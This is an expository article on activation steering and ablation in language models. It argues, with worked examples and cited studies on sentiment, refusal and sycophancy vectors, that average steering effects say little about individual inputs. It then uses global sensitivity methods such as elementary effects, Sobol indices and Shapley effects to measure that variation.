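# Local and Global Validity of Steering and Ablation Results in Language Models

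## Steering, ablation, and local and global effects

Activation steering and ablation change a language model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. In the most common version, a researcher collects some prompts that show a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, and some that lack it, averages the model's activations over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on later prompts tends to increase the behaviour, and removing it tends to reduce the behaviour. Researchers use these methods to control models and to gather evidence about what models represent internally.

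Evidence from steering and ablation is nearly always an average over one set of prompts, but a model in use receives many others. A *local* effect is the effect of an intervention at one input or in a narrow set of inputs. A *global* effect is its effect over a stated distribution of inputs, including how much the effect varies and whether it ever changes sign. Global sensitivity analysis, the statistical study of how a model's output depends on all its inputs varying together, provides measures of global effects.

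### Activations, the residual stream and the logit difference

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector the model computes at one layer and token position for a given input. Below, a(x) is the activation on prompt x at a fixed layer and position.

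The vector that runs through the whole stack is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back. The stream does no computing of its own, and it has anywhere from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Steering is possible because layers already communicate by addition, so a vector that a researcher adds reaches the later layers just as another layer's output would. Those layers' computations are not linear, however, so the vector's effect on their outputs may not be additive.

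After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The *logit difference* is one answer token's logit minus another's. If those two tokens are the only candidates, a difference of 0 means even odds, 2 means about 88% for the first token, and 4 means about 98%. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, prefer the logit difference to the probability because it ranks the results identically and should change more linearly with activations.

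### Computing a direction

Let P be a set of prompts that show the behaviour and N a set that lack it. The *difference-in-means direction* is

v = (average of a(x) over P) − (average of a(x) over N).

In an example where activations have two coordinates, three prompts in P give (7, 5), (5, 8) and (3, 2), which average to (5, 5). Three prompts in N give (1, 0), (0, 2) and (5, 1), which average to (2, 1). The difference between the averages is v = (3, 4), which has length 5.

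Now suppose the prompts come in pairs, first with first and so on. The pairwise differences are (6, 5), (5, 6) and (−2, 1). Their average is again (3, 4), but v alone doesn't show that no single pair has that difference, or that the third pair's difference points slightly the other way (its dot product with v is −6 + 4 = −2).

The vector arithmetic predates the language models. In 2013 researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in a space of word vectors roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". That result did not generalize well either. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

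In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text generation and called it activation addition. They ran a model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one activation from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) grouped techniques for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty under that name.

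Averaging over many pairs of prompts became the standard method with *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). They objected that vectors from one pair did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. The prompts in each of their pairs contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final answer letter, and they took the mean difference in activation at that letter. The subtraction was meant to cancel whatever the two prompts shared, and using hundreds of pairs was meant to average away the noise. Tan and colleagues (2024) used the same method to study how its effect varied from one input to the next.

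### Adding, removing and replacing

*Steering* adds the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength λ:

a′(x) = a(x) + λv.

With the vector above and λ = 0.5, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 3). The formula doesn't specify where in the text to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token. Papers that use the same formula and vector can therefore run somewhat different experiments.

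*Directional ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

a′(x) = a(x) − [(a(x) · v) / ‖v‖²] v.

Zou and colleagues list this operation as projection. For the same activation, (2, 1), and v = (3, 4), the dot product is 10 and ‖v‖² = 25, so the formula subtracts 0.4 times v and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. Unlike steering, which shifts every activation by the same vector, directional ablation subtracts whatever multiple of v makes each activation's component along v zero. Zero need not be a neutral value. In the example, all six original activations across the two groups have positive components along v, so an ablated activation resembles neither group.

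*Component ablation* replaces the output of an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) or of a whole layer with a fixed value, usually zero or the component's mean over some dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Using the mean makes the choice of dataset part of the experimental setup.

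*Activation patching* takes the replacement from another prompt:

a′(x) = a(x_source).

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example of activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the score for "Paris" rises relative to "Rome". Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry information about the landmark. If the first prompt is instead the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching shows where the model stores the language of the sentence. A patching result therefore concerns the difference between two kinds of prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda state that the method supports no claim about behaviour outside the prompt distributions tested.

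### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers commonly justify steering by the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. By Lee and colleagues' count, 447 papers used the phrase in 2025 alone. They did not all mean the same thing by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". For steering, three claims need separating:

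- Readability: some direction w and constant b exist such that w · a(x) + b predicts whether the concept is present. A classifier of this form is a *linear probe*.
- Control: adding the direction changes the model's behaviour in the intended way, at least on average.
- Uniformity: the change is the same for every input.

A probe can read a feature from a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 1) on a positive film review and (−1, −1) on a negative one, and its later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate classifies every review correctly, but adding any multiple of (0, 1) to the activation does not change the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such directions epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output. Lee and colleagues describe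 whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it as logically distinct questions.

In real models, a probe can detect errors that steering with fixed vectors does not correct. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly on most attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 questions, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The same code successfully steered refusal, which makes a programming error unlikely. The probe's confidence on each question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

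The probe was weak, since always guessing the larger class would have scored 66.7%. But Liu also cites a clinical triage study in which probes detected hazards with a score of 98% (chance is 50%), so a faint signal can't explain why four different interventions failed to exploit it.

Steering can also control a model's output without having the same effect on every input. Suppose later layers compute the logit difference by multiplying the activation's two coordinates. Adding λ to the first coordinate then changes the logit difference by λ times the second. On four prompts whose second coordinates are 2, 2, 2 and −2, the changes are 2λ, 2λ, 2λ and −2λ. The average change is +λ, so the method appears to work, but the fourth prompt moves the wrong way (it is an *anti-steerable* input). Zou and colleagues raised a related concern in 2023, that a fixed vector may be a poor means of control because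 it pushes every activation in the same direction regardless of the input.

Steering does have a uniform effect in one setting, the final layer, which also has the best-known theory. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) models the score of each word at this layer as the product of the context's activation a(x) and a vector u for that word. The logit difference between "queen" and "king" is then a(x) · (u_queen − u_king). Adding λv to the activation changes this difference by λv · (u_queen − u_king), which does not depend on a(x), so the shift is the same in every context. The paper proves that if a concept has a direction of the right kind at this layer, adding it raises the probability of that concept in any context and leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. The uniformity applies only to the logit difference for a given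 pair of words. Other pairs shift by different amounts, and a probability already near 100% can rise only slightly.

The proof covers only the final layer, but people mostly steer at other layers. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments repeatedly find the strongest steering effects in the middle layers, for reasons nobody has yet explained. A vector added there still passes through many nonlinear layers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) adds a geometric argument against the ideal of changing only one concept. Three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles to each other in a two-dimensional space, so moving one must disturb another.

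Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a feature is represented linearly should specify the model, layer, feature and input distribution, and say whether the claim is about the representation's formation or its use. By that standard, the claim that "sentiment is linear" is not yet testable.

### The effect of an intervention and its range

Write m(x, λ) for the logit difference on prompt x when the researcher steers with strength λ. The effect of steering is

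E(x, λ) = m(x, λ) − m(x, 0).

The effect of a steering intervention depends on both the prompt and the strength λ, while the effect of an ablation or a patch, which has no variable strength, depends on the prompt alone. Tan and colleagues introduced *steerability*, the slope of a straight line fitted to the score m at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They fit the line either to scores averaged over a dataset or to the scores of one input. If the same strengths are used throughout, the dataset's slope is the mean of the individual slopes. A dataset in which every input has slope 1 therefore has the same steerability as one in which half the inputs have slope 3 and half have slope −1. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) says that in practice steering vectors work on average, but their effects vary across samples and are unreliable for many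 behaviours.

Any such average is also taken over some range of inputs, and we can distinguish four ranges. The narrowest is the *extraction set*, the prompts that produced the direction. Success there is weak evidence, because the vector may reflect incidental features of those prompts. Next are *fresh prompts of the same kind*. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, tested on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions in the same format as the originals. *Shifted prompts* are deliberately different, for example with an added system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or a change from multiple choice to free text. *Real use* is whatever people and software send the model, in proportions the experimenter usually doesn't know.

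The effect of an intervention can change greatly between similar ranges of inputs. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed a difference-in-means direction for sentiment from template film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was" followed by an adjective. They then patched in only the component along that direction from a review of the opposite sentiment. This reversed the model's sentiment classification 81.8% of the time on template reviews with held-out adjectives, but only 17.4% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of real one-sentence film reviews. A random direction reversed it 0.6% of the time on the treebank, so the computed direction still carried sentiment there, but its effect was much smaller even though both datasets were film reviews.

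A steering vector can fail in a narrow range of settings and still work in a wider one. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding a sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer on held-out multiple-choice questions, from 0.63 to 0.60, but increased sycophancy in open-ended answers, as graded by GPT-4.

The same experiments show why an average effect means little without the mix of inputs behind it. With no system prompt, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of refusing from 0.78 to 0.86. With a system prompt that already encouraged refusal, it lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.92. These are small differences on 50 questions, and the second starts near the ceiling, so the decrease may be noise. If both differences are real, the vector would reduce refusals on average in any deployment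 where more than about 73% of conversations had the encouraging system prompt and the rest had none.

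## What global sensitivity analysis says about an average effect

In a computer model of a river, reactor or epidemic, the size of one input's effect on the output may depend on the values of the other inputs. People who build such models faced this problem, which also arises with the refusal vector, long before steering existed. Sensitivity analysts call the inputs they vary *factors*. In a steering experiment, the output can be the logit difference, and the factors are the intervention and the features of the prompt, such as its topic, language and answer format, and whether a system prompt precedes it.

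An invented model with two factors is small enough to check by hand:

Y = Z1(1 + 2·Z2).

Y is the logit difference. Z1 is the steering, +1 if the researcher adds the vector and −1 if the researcher subtracts it. Z2 is the context, +1 for a multiple-choice question, say, and −1 for an open-ended one. There are four possible outputs:

| Context | Y, vector subtracted | Y, vector added | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
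| Z2 = +1 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Z2 = −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The slope is the change in Y per unit of steering. The vector has a strong effect in the intended direction on multiple-choice questions but moves Y in the wrong direction on open-ended ones.

### Derivatives and one-at-a-time changes

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the partial derivative, the slope of the output with respect to one factor while the others stay fixed. This measure is local, and Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, give two reasons why its value at one point may not hold elsewhere. If the output is a curved function of the factor, the slope changes along the curve. If factors interact, the slope also changes with the values of the other factors. In the invented model, the derivative with respect to Z1 is 1 + 2·Z2, so a researcher who tests only multiple-choice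 questions will measure 3 every time and have no reason to suspect that it can also be −1.

A *one-at-a-time* design uses larger steps. The analyst picks a baseline, moves one factor, puts it back, and moves the next. Suppose the baseline is a multiple-choice question with the vector subtracted, where Y = −3. Adding the vector instead raises Y by 6, and switching to an open-ended question while still subtracting the vector raises Y by 4. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give −3 + 6 + 4 = 7, but Y is actually −1. The difference of −8 is the interaction, which a one-at-a-time design can't detect because the analyst never moves both factors together.

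Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues warn in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that results can also depend heavily on the size of the step, and that analysts generally overlook this. For steering, the step is the strength λ. If a vector changed the logit difference by λ(2 − λ), a researcher would measure an average slope of 1.5 at strength 0.5, zero at strength 2, and −1 at strength 3.

*Global* designs spread the test points over the whole space of factor values and change several factors at once. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) argue for them geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Each combination of factor values is a point in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per factor. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one factor at a time by up to ½ reaches only points within the ball that just touches the cube's faces, and none near a corner, where several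 factors are extreme at once. In three dimensions the ball fills about half the cube. In ten dimensions it fills 0.25%, and the corners are more than three times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. The 0.25% figure overstates the coverage, because the points all lie on ten lines through the ball.

Changing one prompt feature at a time also leaves most combinations of features untested. Ten features with two values each make 1,024 combinations, and a researcher who starts from one base prompt tests only 11 of them this way.

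Saltelli (2016) likened this to "a state of total blindness", which is too strong. The argument is about coverage, and a few hundred random points don't fill a ten-dimensional cube either. If the effects of the factors are additive, 11 prompts are enough to predict the other 1,013, but we can't tell from those 11 whether the effects are additive.

Additivity isn't a safe assumption for language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open-source models and found that subtle changes to a prompt can severely disturb the interactions among its parts, even when the model's output stays the same. This evidence is indirect because the study measured interactions within the prompt, not between the prompt and a steering vector.

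One-at-a-time designs remain common in fields that have used computer models for decades. Saltelli and colleagues took the twenty most-cited sensitivity analysis papers from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 subject areas, and kept 280 after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. They report that 42% failed to explore the input space properly, but this figure depends on how unclear cases are treated, and their conclusion gives estimates from just over 20% to 65%. Their table lists 34% of the papers as one-at-a-time, 41% as global, and 25% as unclear or without a sensitivity analysis. Only about 7% used a clearly linear model, the case in which a one-at-a-time design is adequate.

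Part of the appeal of changing one factor at a time, they suggest, is that any change in the output must come from that factor. Steering experiments share this strength, because running the same prompt with and without the vector shows the vector's effect on that prompt. It would be a mistake to stop at one prompt, or at many prompts that differ only in wording.

A study can keep changing one factor at a time if it repeats the changes from many random starting points, as *radial* designs do. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) describes the ordinary one-at-a-time analysis as a radial design of size one, and presents the repeated version as an improvement that takes little extra computation. A steering study that measures the effect on each of 500 prompts already has this form for the steering factor, and is global with respect to whatever population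 those prompts represent.

### Steering effects as elementary effects

Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, introduced the standard way to summarise such a design. The *elementary effect* of factor i at a point x is

d_i(x) = [y(x with factor i raised by Δ) − y(x)] / Δ,

where Δ is the size of the step. For steering, the step is the strength λ, so the elementary effect at prompt x is E(x, λ)/λ, the effect of steering divided by its strength. The steerability of a single input is a close relative.

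Morris summarised the elementary effects of each factor by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. According to *Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (2013), a factor with small μ and small σ has little influence, while one with large μ and small σ has a strong and nearly linear effect. A large σ means that the effect is nonlinear or depends on other factors, whatever the value of μ.

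σ is easier to interpret in a steering experiment than in Morris's method. Morris's method also varies the factor's starting value, so a curved response adds to σ. A steering experiment usually starts every prompt at strength zero and ends at the same λ, so curvature in λ alone can't make the effect differ between prompts. If the output measure has no random noise, all the spread in effects across prompts comes from interaction between the vector and the prompt.

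An influential factor can have a mean effect, μ, near zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. To address this, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, added the mean of the absolute values of the effects, μ*. If μ and μ* are both high, the factor nearly always pushes the output in the same direction. If μ is low and μ* is high, the sign of the effect depends on the other factors.

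In the invented model with equal numbers of both contexts, the slopes are 3 and −1, so their mean (μ) is 1, their mean absolute value (μ*) is 2 and their standard deviation is 2. A vector with a slope of 1 on every prompt would have the same mean, but a mean absolute value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0. Half the gap between μ* and μ is the average backward movement per prompt, which is 0.5 for the first vector and 0 for the second.

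Measures that discard the signs of effects before comparing them can miss a reversal. Saltelli (2007), in *Screening active inputs in factor-rich models*, proposed detecting interactions by comparing a factor's effect at two settings of the other factors. The idea is sound, but the formula compares only the absolute sizes of the two effects. If a vector had slopes of 2 and −2 in two contexts, the formula would give an interaction of zero, so steering researchers should subtract the signed effects instead.

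Taking the absolute value can also make noise in the output look like an effect. Morris designed the method for deterministic computer models. A logit difference is nearly deterministic, since the same activations give the same score, but a grade for sampled text can vary between runs. If a vector has no effect and the grades vary randomly, the mean effect will be near zero but the mean absolute effect will still be positive. Repeating the measurement with a random vector, or between two unsteered runs, gives a baseline for that noise.

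### Dividing up the variance

Elementary effects show how far a factor moves the output. Variance-based analysis instead starts from the total variation in the output and divides it among the factors. For two independent factors,

V(Y) = V1 + V2 + V12.

V(Y) is the variance of the output when all factors vary. V1 is the variance of the average output across settings of Z1, V2 is the same for Z2, and V12 is the remaining variance, which comes from their interaction. With more factors, V(Y) is the sum of a term for every factor, every pair, every triple and so on.

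Dividing by V(Y) turns these into shares, which analysts call Sobol indices after Ilya Sobol, who laid out the framework in 1993. The *first-order index* counts a factor's effect alone, and the *total index* adds every interaction in which the factor takes part:

S_i = V[E(Y | Z_i)] / V(Y)

T_i = E[V(Y | all factors except Z_i)] / V(Y).

The first formula averages the output at each value of factor i and takes the variance of those averages. The second holds every other factor fixed, takes the variance that factor i produces, and averages that variance over the settings of the other factors. *Beyond Importance* (2026) measures indices of this type for components inside transformers.

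Here are the steps for the invented model, with both factors balanced.

- The four outputs are 3, −3, −1 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their mean square is 5, so V(Y) = 5.
- With the vector added, the average output over the two contexts is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. With it subtracted, the average is −1. The variance of those two averages gives V1 = 1.
- In each context, the average over the two steering settings is 0, so V2 = 0.
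- The interaction is the remainder, V12 = 5 − 1 − 0 = 4.

Steering therefore has a first-order index of 0.2 and a total index of 1. Context has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.8. The two total indices add up to 1.8 because both include the interaction.

Saltelli and colleagues interpret the first-order index as the expected fraction of the output's variance that fixing the factor would remove. Fixing the steering at "add" leaves outputs of 3 and −1, whose variance is 4, a fifth less than the original 5. Fixing the context gives a variance of 9 for multiple-choice questions and 1 for open-ended ones. These average 5, so fixing the context removes no variance on average, even though the context determines the direction of the vector's effect. An analyst who ranked factors by first-order index alone would discard the context. This is why Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in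 *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, use the total index to decide whether a factor is negligible.

For steering with two settings, each used in half the runs on every prompt, the indices follow directly from the elementary effects. Write a prompt's output as g + Z1·s, where g is its average over the two settings and s is its slope. The average output over all prompts is then the mean of g plus Z1·μ, which has variance μ². Within one prompt the variance is s², and the average of s² over prompts is μ² + σ². Therefore

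S1 / T1 = μ² / (μ² + σ²).

The ratio is the fraction of the vector's total contribution that is common to all prompts. In the example, it is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The ratio is one half when the standard deviation of the slopes equals their mean.

This ratio is usually more informative about a vector than S1 alone, because prompts also differ in their scores before any steering. Suppose multiple-choice questions scored much higher than open-ended ones without steering, so that Y = Z1(1 + 2·Z2) + 5·Z2. The vector's effect on each prompt is unchanged, but the variance of the output rises from 5 to 30, and the first-order and total indices of steering fall from 0.2 and 1 to 0.03 and 0.17. Their ratio is still 0.2.

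Panickssery and colleagues' refusal experiment provides real numbers for the same calculation. The vector made refusal more likely when there was no system prompt and slightly less likely when a system prompt encouraged refusal. If the four conditions are equally common, the system prompt alone accounts for 78% of the variance among the four average probabilities, steering alone for 4% and their interaction for 18%. The ratio S1/T1 is 0.17, slightly below the invented model's. These averages leave out all the variation between questions. If the differences are not noise, most of the vector's effect in this experiment depended on the system prompt.

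### Jansen's estimator

A researcher can't average over every possible prompt, so in practice the indices come from samples. Puy and colleagues describe the usual scheme. The analyst draws two independent tables of factor values, A and B, with one row per run and one column per factor. A third table is a copy of A with column i taken from B. Corresponding rows of A and the copy therefore agree on everything except factor i. *Jansen's estimator* of the total index is the mean squared difference between their outputs, divided by twice the variance:

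T_i ≈ average of (Y − Y′)² / [2·V(Y)].

The factor of two is there because the squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution is, on average, twice that distribution's variance.

In the example, redrawing the steering leaves it unchanged half the time. Otherwise, Y changes by 6 on a multiple-choice question and by 2 on an open-ended one. The mean squared difference is ½ × (36 + 4)/2 = 10, and dividing by twice the variance, 2 × 5, gives steering a total index of 1. Redrawing the context changes Y by 4 half the time, so the mean squared difference is 8 and the total index for context is 0.8. Both indices match the exact values.

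Steering researchers usually compare both settings on every prompt instead of drawing the setting at random. The two runs in each pair then always have different settings, so the mean squared difference is 20 instead of 10, and researchers have to divide it by four times the variance to get the same index. They have to compute that variance over the pooled runs from both settings.

A companion formula gives the first-order index of factor i. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), which applies both formulas to a model of infection, computes it from pairs of runs that share only factor i, with all other factors redrawn. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference within pairs to twice the variance. In the steering example, keeping the steering and redrawing the context gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.2.

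Jansen's estimator is one of many, and comparisons between them tend to depend on the test problem. To address this, Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 factors, and varied the sampling method, the number of runs, the distribution of the factors and the amount of interaction. Jansen's was among the most accurate both for ranking factors and for estimating the total index. None of the test functions was a language model, but they covered a wide range of shapes, including discontinuous and periodic ones.

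Other methods, called *given-data* methods, estimate Sobol indices from existing inputs and outputs, without specially paired runs. They would suit anyone with a large log of prompts and scores. Xiao (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, extended them to models with more than 10,000 inputs, such as neural networks. Xiao also found that the usual practice of grouping input values into bins of equal probability can bias the estimates substantially, even in large samples.

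### The same model with a different mix of contexts

So far, the two contexts have been equally common. Suppose 90% of prompts are multiple-choice questions. The mean slope becomes 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6. The variance of the output is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, and V1 is 2.6², or 6.76, so the first-order index of steering rises from 0.2 to 0.82. This increase comes entirely from the different mix of prompts, since the model and the vector's effect on each prompt are unchanged.

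| Share of prompts with Z2 = +1 | Mean slope | Mean absolute slope | Standard deviation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0% | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The vector's effect looks perfectly uniform if all the questions are multiple-choice, and also uniform, but in the opposite direction, if they are all open-ended. If 25% are multiple-choice, the average effect is exactly zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector does nothing, although it changes every output.

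The first-order index is 0.2 at both 50% and 10%, even though the vector's average effect is in the intended direction in one case and the opposite direction in the other. A Sobol index can't replace the mean effect because squaring removes the sign. The total index is 1 throughout this model because there would be no variation without steering. If the contexts also differed in their unsteered scores, the total index would be lower and would depend on the mix of contexts.

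Which row of the table applies depends on where the vector will be used, so analysing the model can't settle it. Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to be frank about how they chose the distributions of their factors, since those choices are uncertain too. For a steering vector, this means reporting the mix of prompts along with the average. If the mix in real use is unknown, reporting the effect separately for each kind of context lets readers apply their own weights. Readers who have the slopes of 3 and −1, and not just the average of 2.6, can work out that the average effect is positive whenever more than a quarter of prompts are multiple-choice questions.

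However, reweighting works only for contexts that the researcher sampled and labelled. If a third, unsampled kind of context had a slope of −5, no reweighting of the first two would reveal it.

### When features of the input go together

Dividing variance into separate parts assumes that the factors vary independently. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, point out that without independence the division is not unique. Features of text are rarely independent. For example, legal questions tend to be long and formal, and code tends to come with instructions about format.

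Razavi and colleagues distinguish correlation from interaction, either of which can occur without the other. Two factors are correlated if they tend to occur together in the prompts, whatever the model does with them, and they interact if the effect of one on the model's response depends on the other.

Adding a third feature, Z3, to the invented model shows how correlation affects the indices. Z3 is +1 if the prompt contains the word "choose" and −1 if it doesn't. The model ignores this word, but in this dataset every multiple-choice question contains it and no open-ended question does. The total index of Z2 is the variance that remains after fixing all the other features. Fixing Z3 now fixes Z2 as well, so no variance remains, and the total index of Z2 falls from 0.8 to 0. A total index of 0 is usually read as meaning that the feature is negligible, but changing the question's format still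 reverses the effect of the vector.

One reply is to compute two versions of each index. The *full* version includes the contribution a factor shares with others through correlation, and the *independent* version excludes it. For Z2, the full total index would be 0.8 and the independent one 0. The gap is a sign that the feature matters but its contribution can't be separated from another feature's.

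*Shapley effects* are another way to handle correlated inputs, based on the theory of how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, start from the share of the output's variance that a group of factors explains together. A factor's Shapley effect is the increase in this share when the factor is added to the group, averaged over all possible orders of adding the factors one by one. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1, even when factors are correlated.

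With only Z1 and Z2 in the model, the factors can be added in two orders. If steering is added first, it explains 0.2 of the variance, and context then adds 0.8. If context is added first, it explains none of the variance, and steering then adds 1. The averages over the two orders are 0.6 for steering and 0.4 for context. Each factor's average equals its first-order index plus half of the interaction.

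Adding the word "choose" as a third factor gives six possible orders of the factors, and the Shapley effects become 0.73 for steering, 0.13 for the question's format and 0.13 for the word. The model ignores the word, but it gets as much credit as the format because each determines the other in this dataset. The credit for steering also rises from 0.6 to 0.73, although the vector's effect hasn't changed. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) lists both underlying problems. Shapley effects can assign a positive value to a factor that has no effect on the output, and they can't separate interaction from dependence. They also take a lot of computation, since the number of groups of factors doubles with each extra factor.

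Much of this difficulty is avoidable when the question is whether a vector works everywhere. The researcher decides when to apply the vector and can run both settings on every prompt, so steering is independent of all features of the text by design. Treating the whole prompt as a single factor, whatever its internal correlations, leaves only two independent factors, the vector and the prompt. The first-order and total indices of steering then keep their usual meaning, and in the example with the word "choose" they are still 0.2 and 1. Grouping factors is established practice. The variance decomposition extends to groups, and Campolongo and colleagues adapted the mean absolute effect to them too, though this loses the relative strength of the factors within a group.

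Dependence becomes an obstacle at the next step, when the researcher wants to know which feature of the prompt makes the vector fail. If the format and the word always occur together in the dataset, no index can separate their effects. The researcher needs prompts that have one without the other, such as open-ended questions that contain "choose". Some combinations will be easy to write, but others will be so unnatural that results on them have little bearing on real use.

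### Rare failures and the choice of output

A sensitivity index describes one output of a model, and other outputs can depend on the factors differently. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the output to fit the question. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector had opposite effects on multiple-choice answers and free text, so an index for one of these outputs would not show how the other depends on the factors.

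Variance can also be the wrong thing to study. Suppose that 99% of prompts in the invented model are multiple-choice questions. The mean slope is 2.96 and the first-order index of steering is 0.98. The total index of context is only 0.02, low enough that an analyst might drop it as negligible. Yet the vector moves 1% of prompts the wrong way. If the vector is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and those requests are concentrated in that 1%, the variance is close to irrelevant.

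Engineers who study failures of aircraft or nuclear plants have the same problem. Monteiro and colleagues note that an engineer may learn little about why a system fails from a standard analysis of its output. One alternative is to compute the Sobol indices of a yes-or-no variable for whether a failure occurred, instead of those of the output. They call these *target* indices. In the invented model, we can define failure as the vector moving the score against the intended direction. This happens exactly when Z2 = −1, so the context has a target index of 1 and steering has a target index of 0. The context therefore accounts for all of the variance in failure, although it accounted for 2% of the variance in the score.

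Target indices work only if the sample contains some failures. If one prompt in a hundred fails, a random test set of 50 prompts has about a 60% chance of containing no failures, and every prompt in it would then show a slope of 3.

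## How much the effect varies among similar inputs

A steering vector can fail on the same kind of questions that were used to extract it. In 2024, Tan and colleagues extracted vectors from 40 datasets and tested each one on held-out questions from its own dataset, about 500 in most cases. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

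### A slope for each question

Most of these datasets come from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models for traits such as narcissism, religious belief or a wish to avoid shutdown. Each question offers two answers, marked (A) and (B), one of which shows the trait. The answers are full sentences in some datasets and "Yes" and "No" in the persona datasets, which ask whether the model would say a given statement. The experimenters shuffled the letters and the Yes/No answers so that each went with the trait equally often.

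They used 40% of each dataset to extract the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the letter of the trait answer and the other letter at seven evenly spaced steering strengths. A question's steerability is the slope of this difference as strength increases, and a question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

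Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some anti-steerable questions, whose slopes were negative. The slopes tended to form one broad cluster in datasets with a high median slope, such as one about accepting a change to a neutral goal. In datasets with a low median slope, such as one about preferring short-term rewards, they more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, so the average may be close to the slopes of very few questions.

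A random vector would move about half of the questions the wrong way, so the worst extracted vectors did little better than chance at moving questions the right way. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause, because when Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets, they got the same layer in almost every case. They suggest that some datasets were too small or too poor in quality, that the model doesn't represent some behaviours linearly, or that it represents what we see as one behaviour as several.

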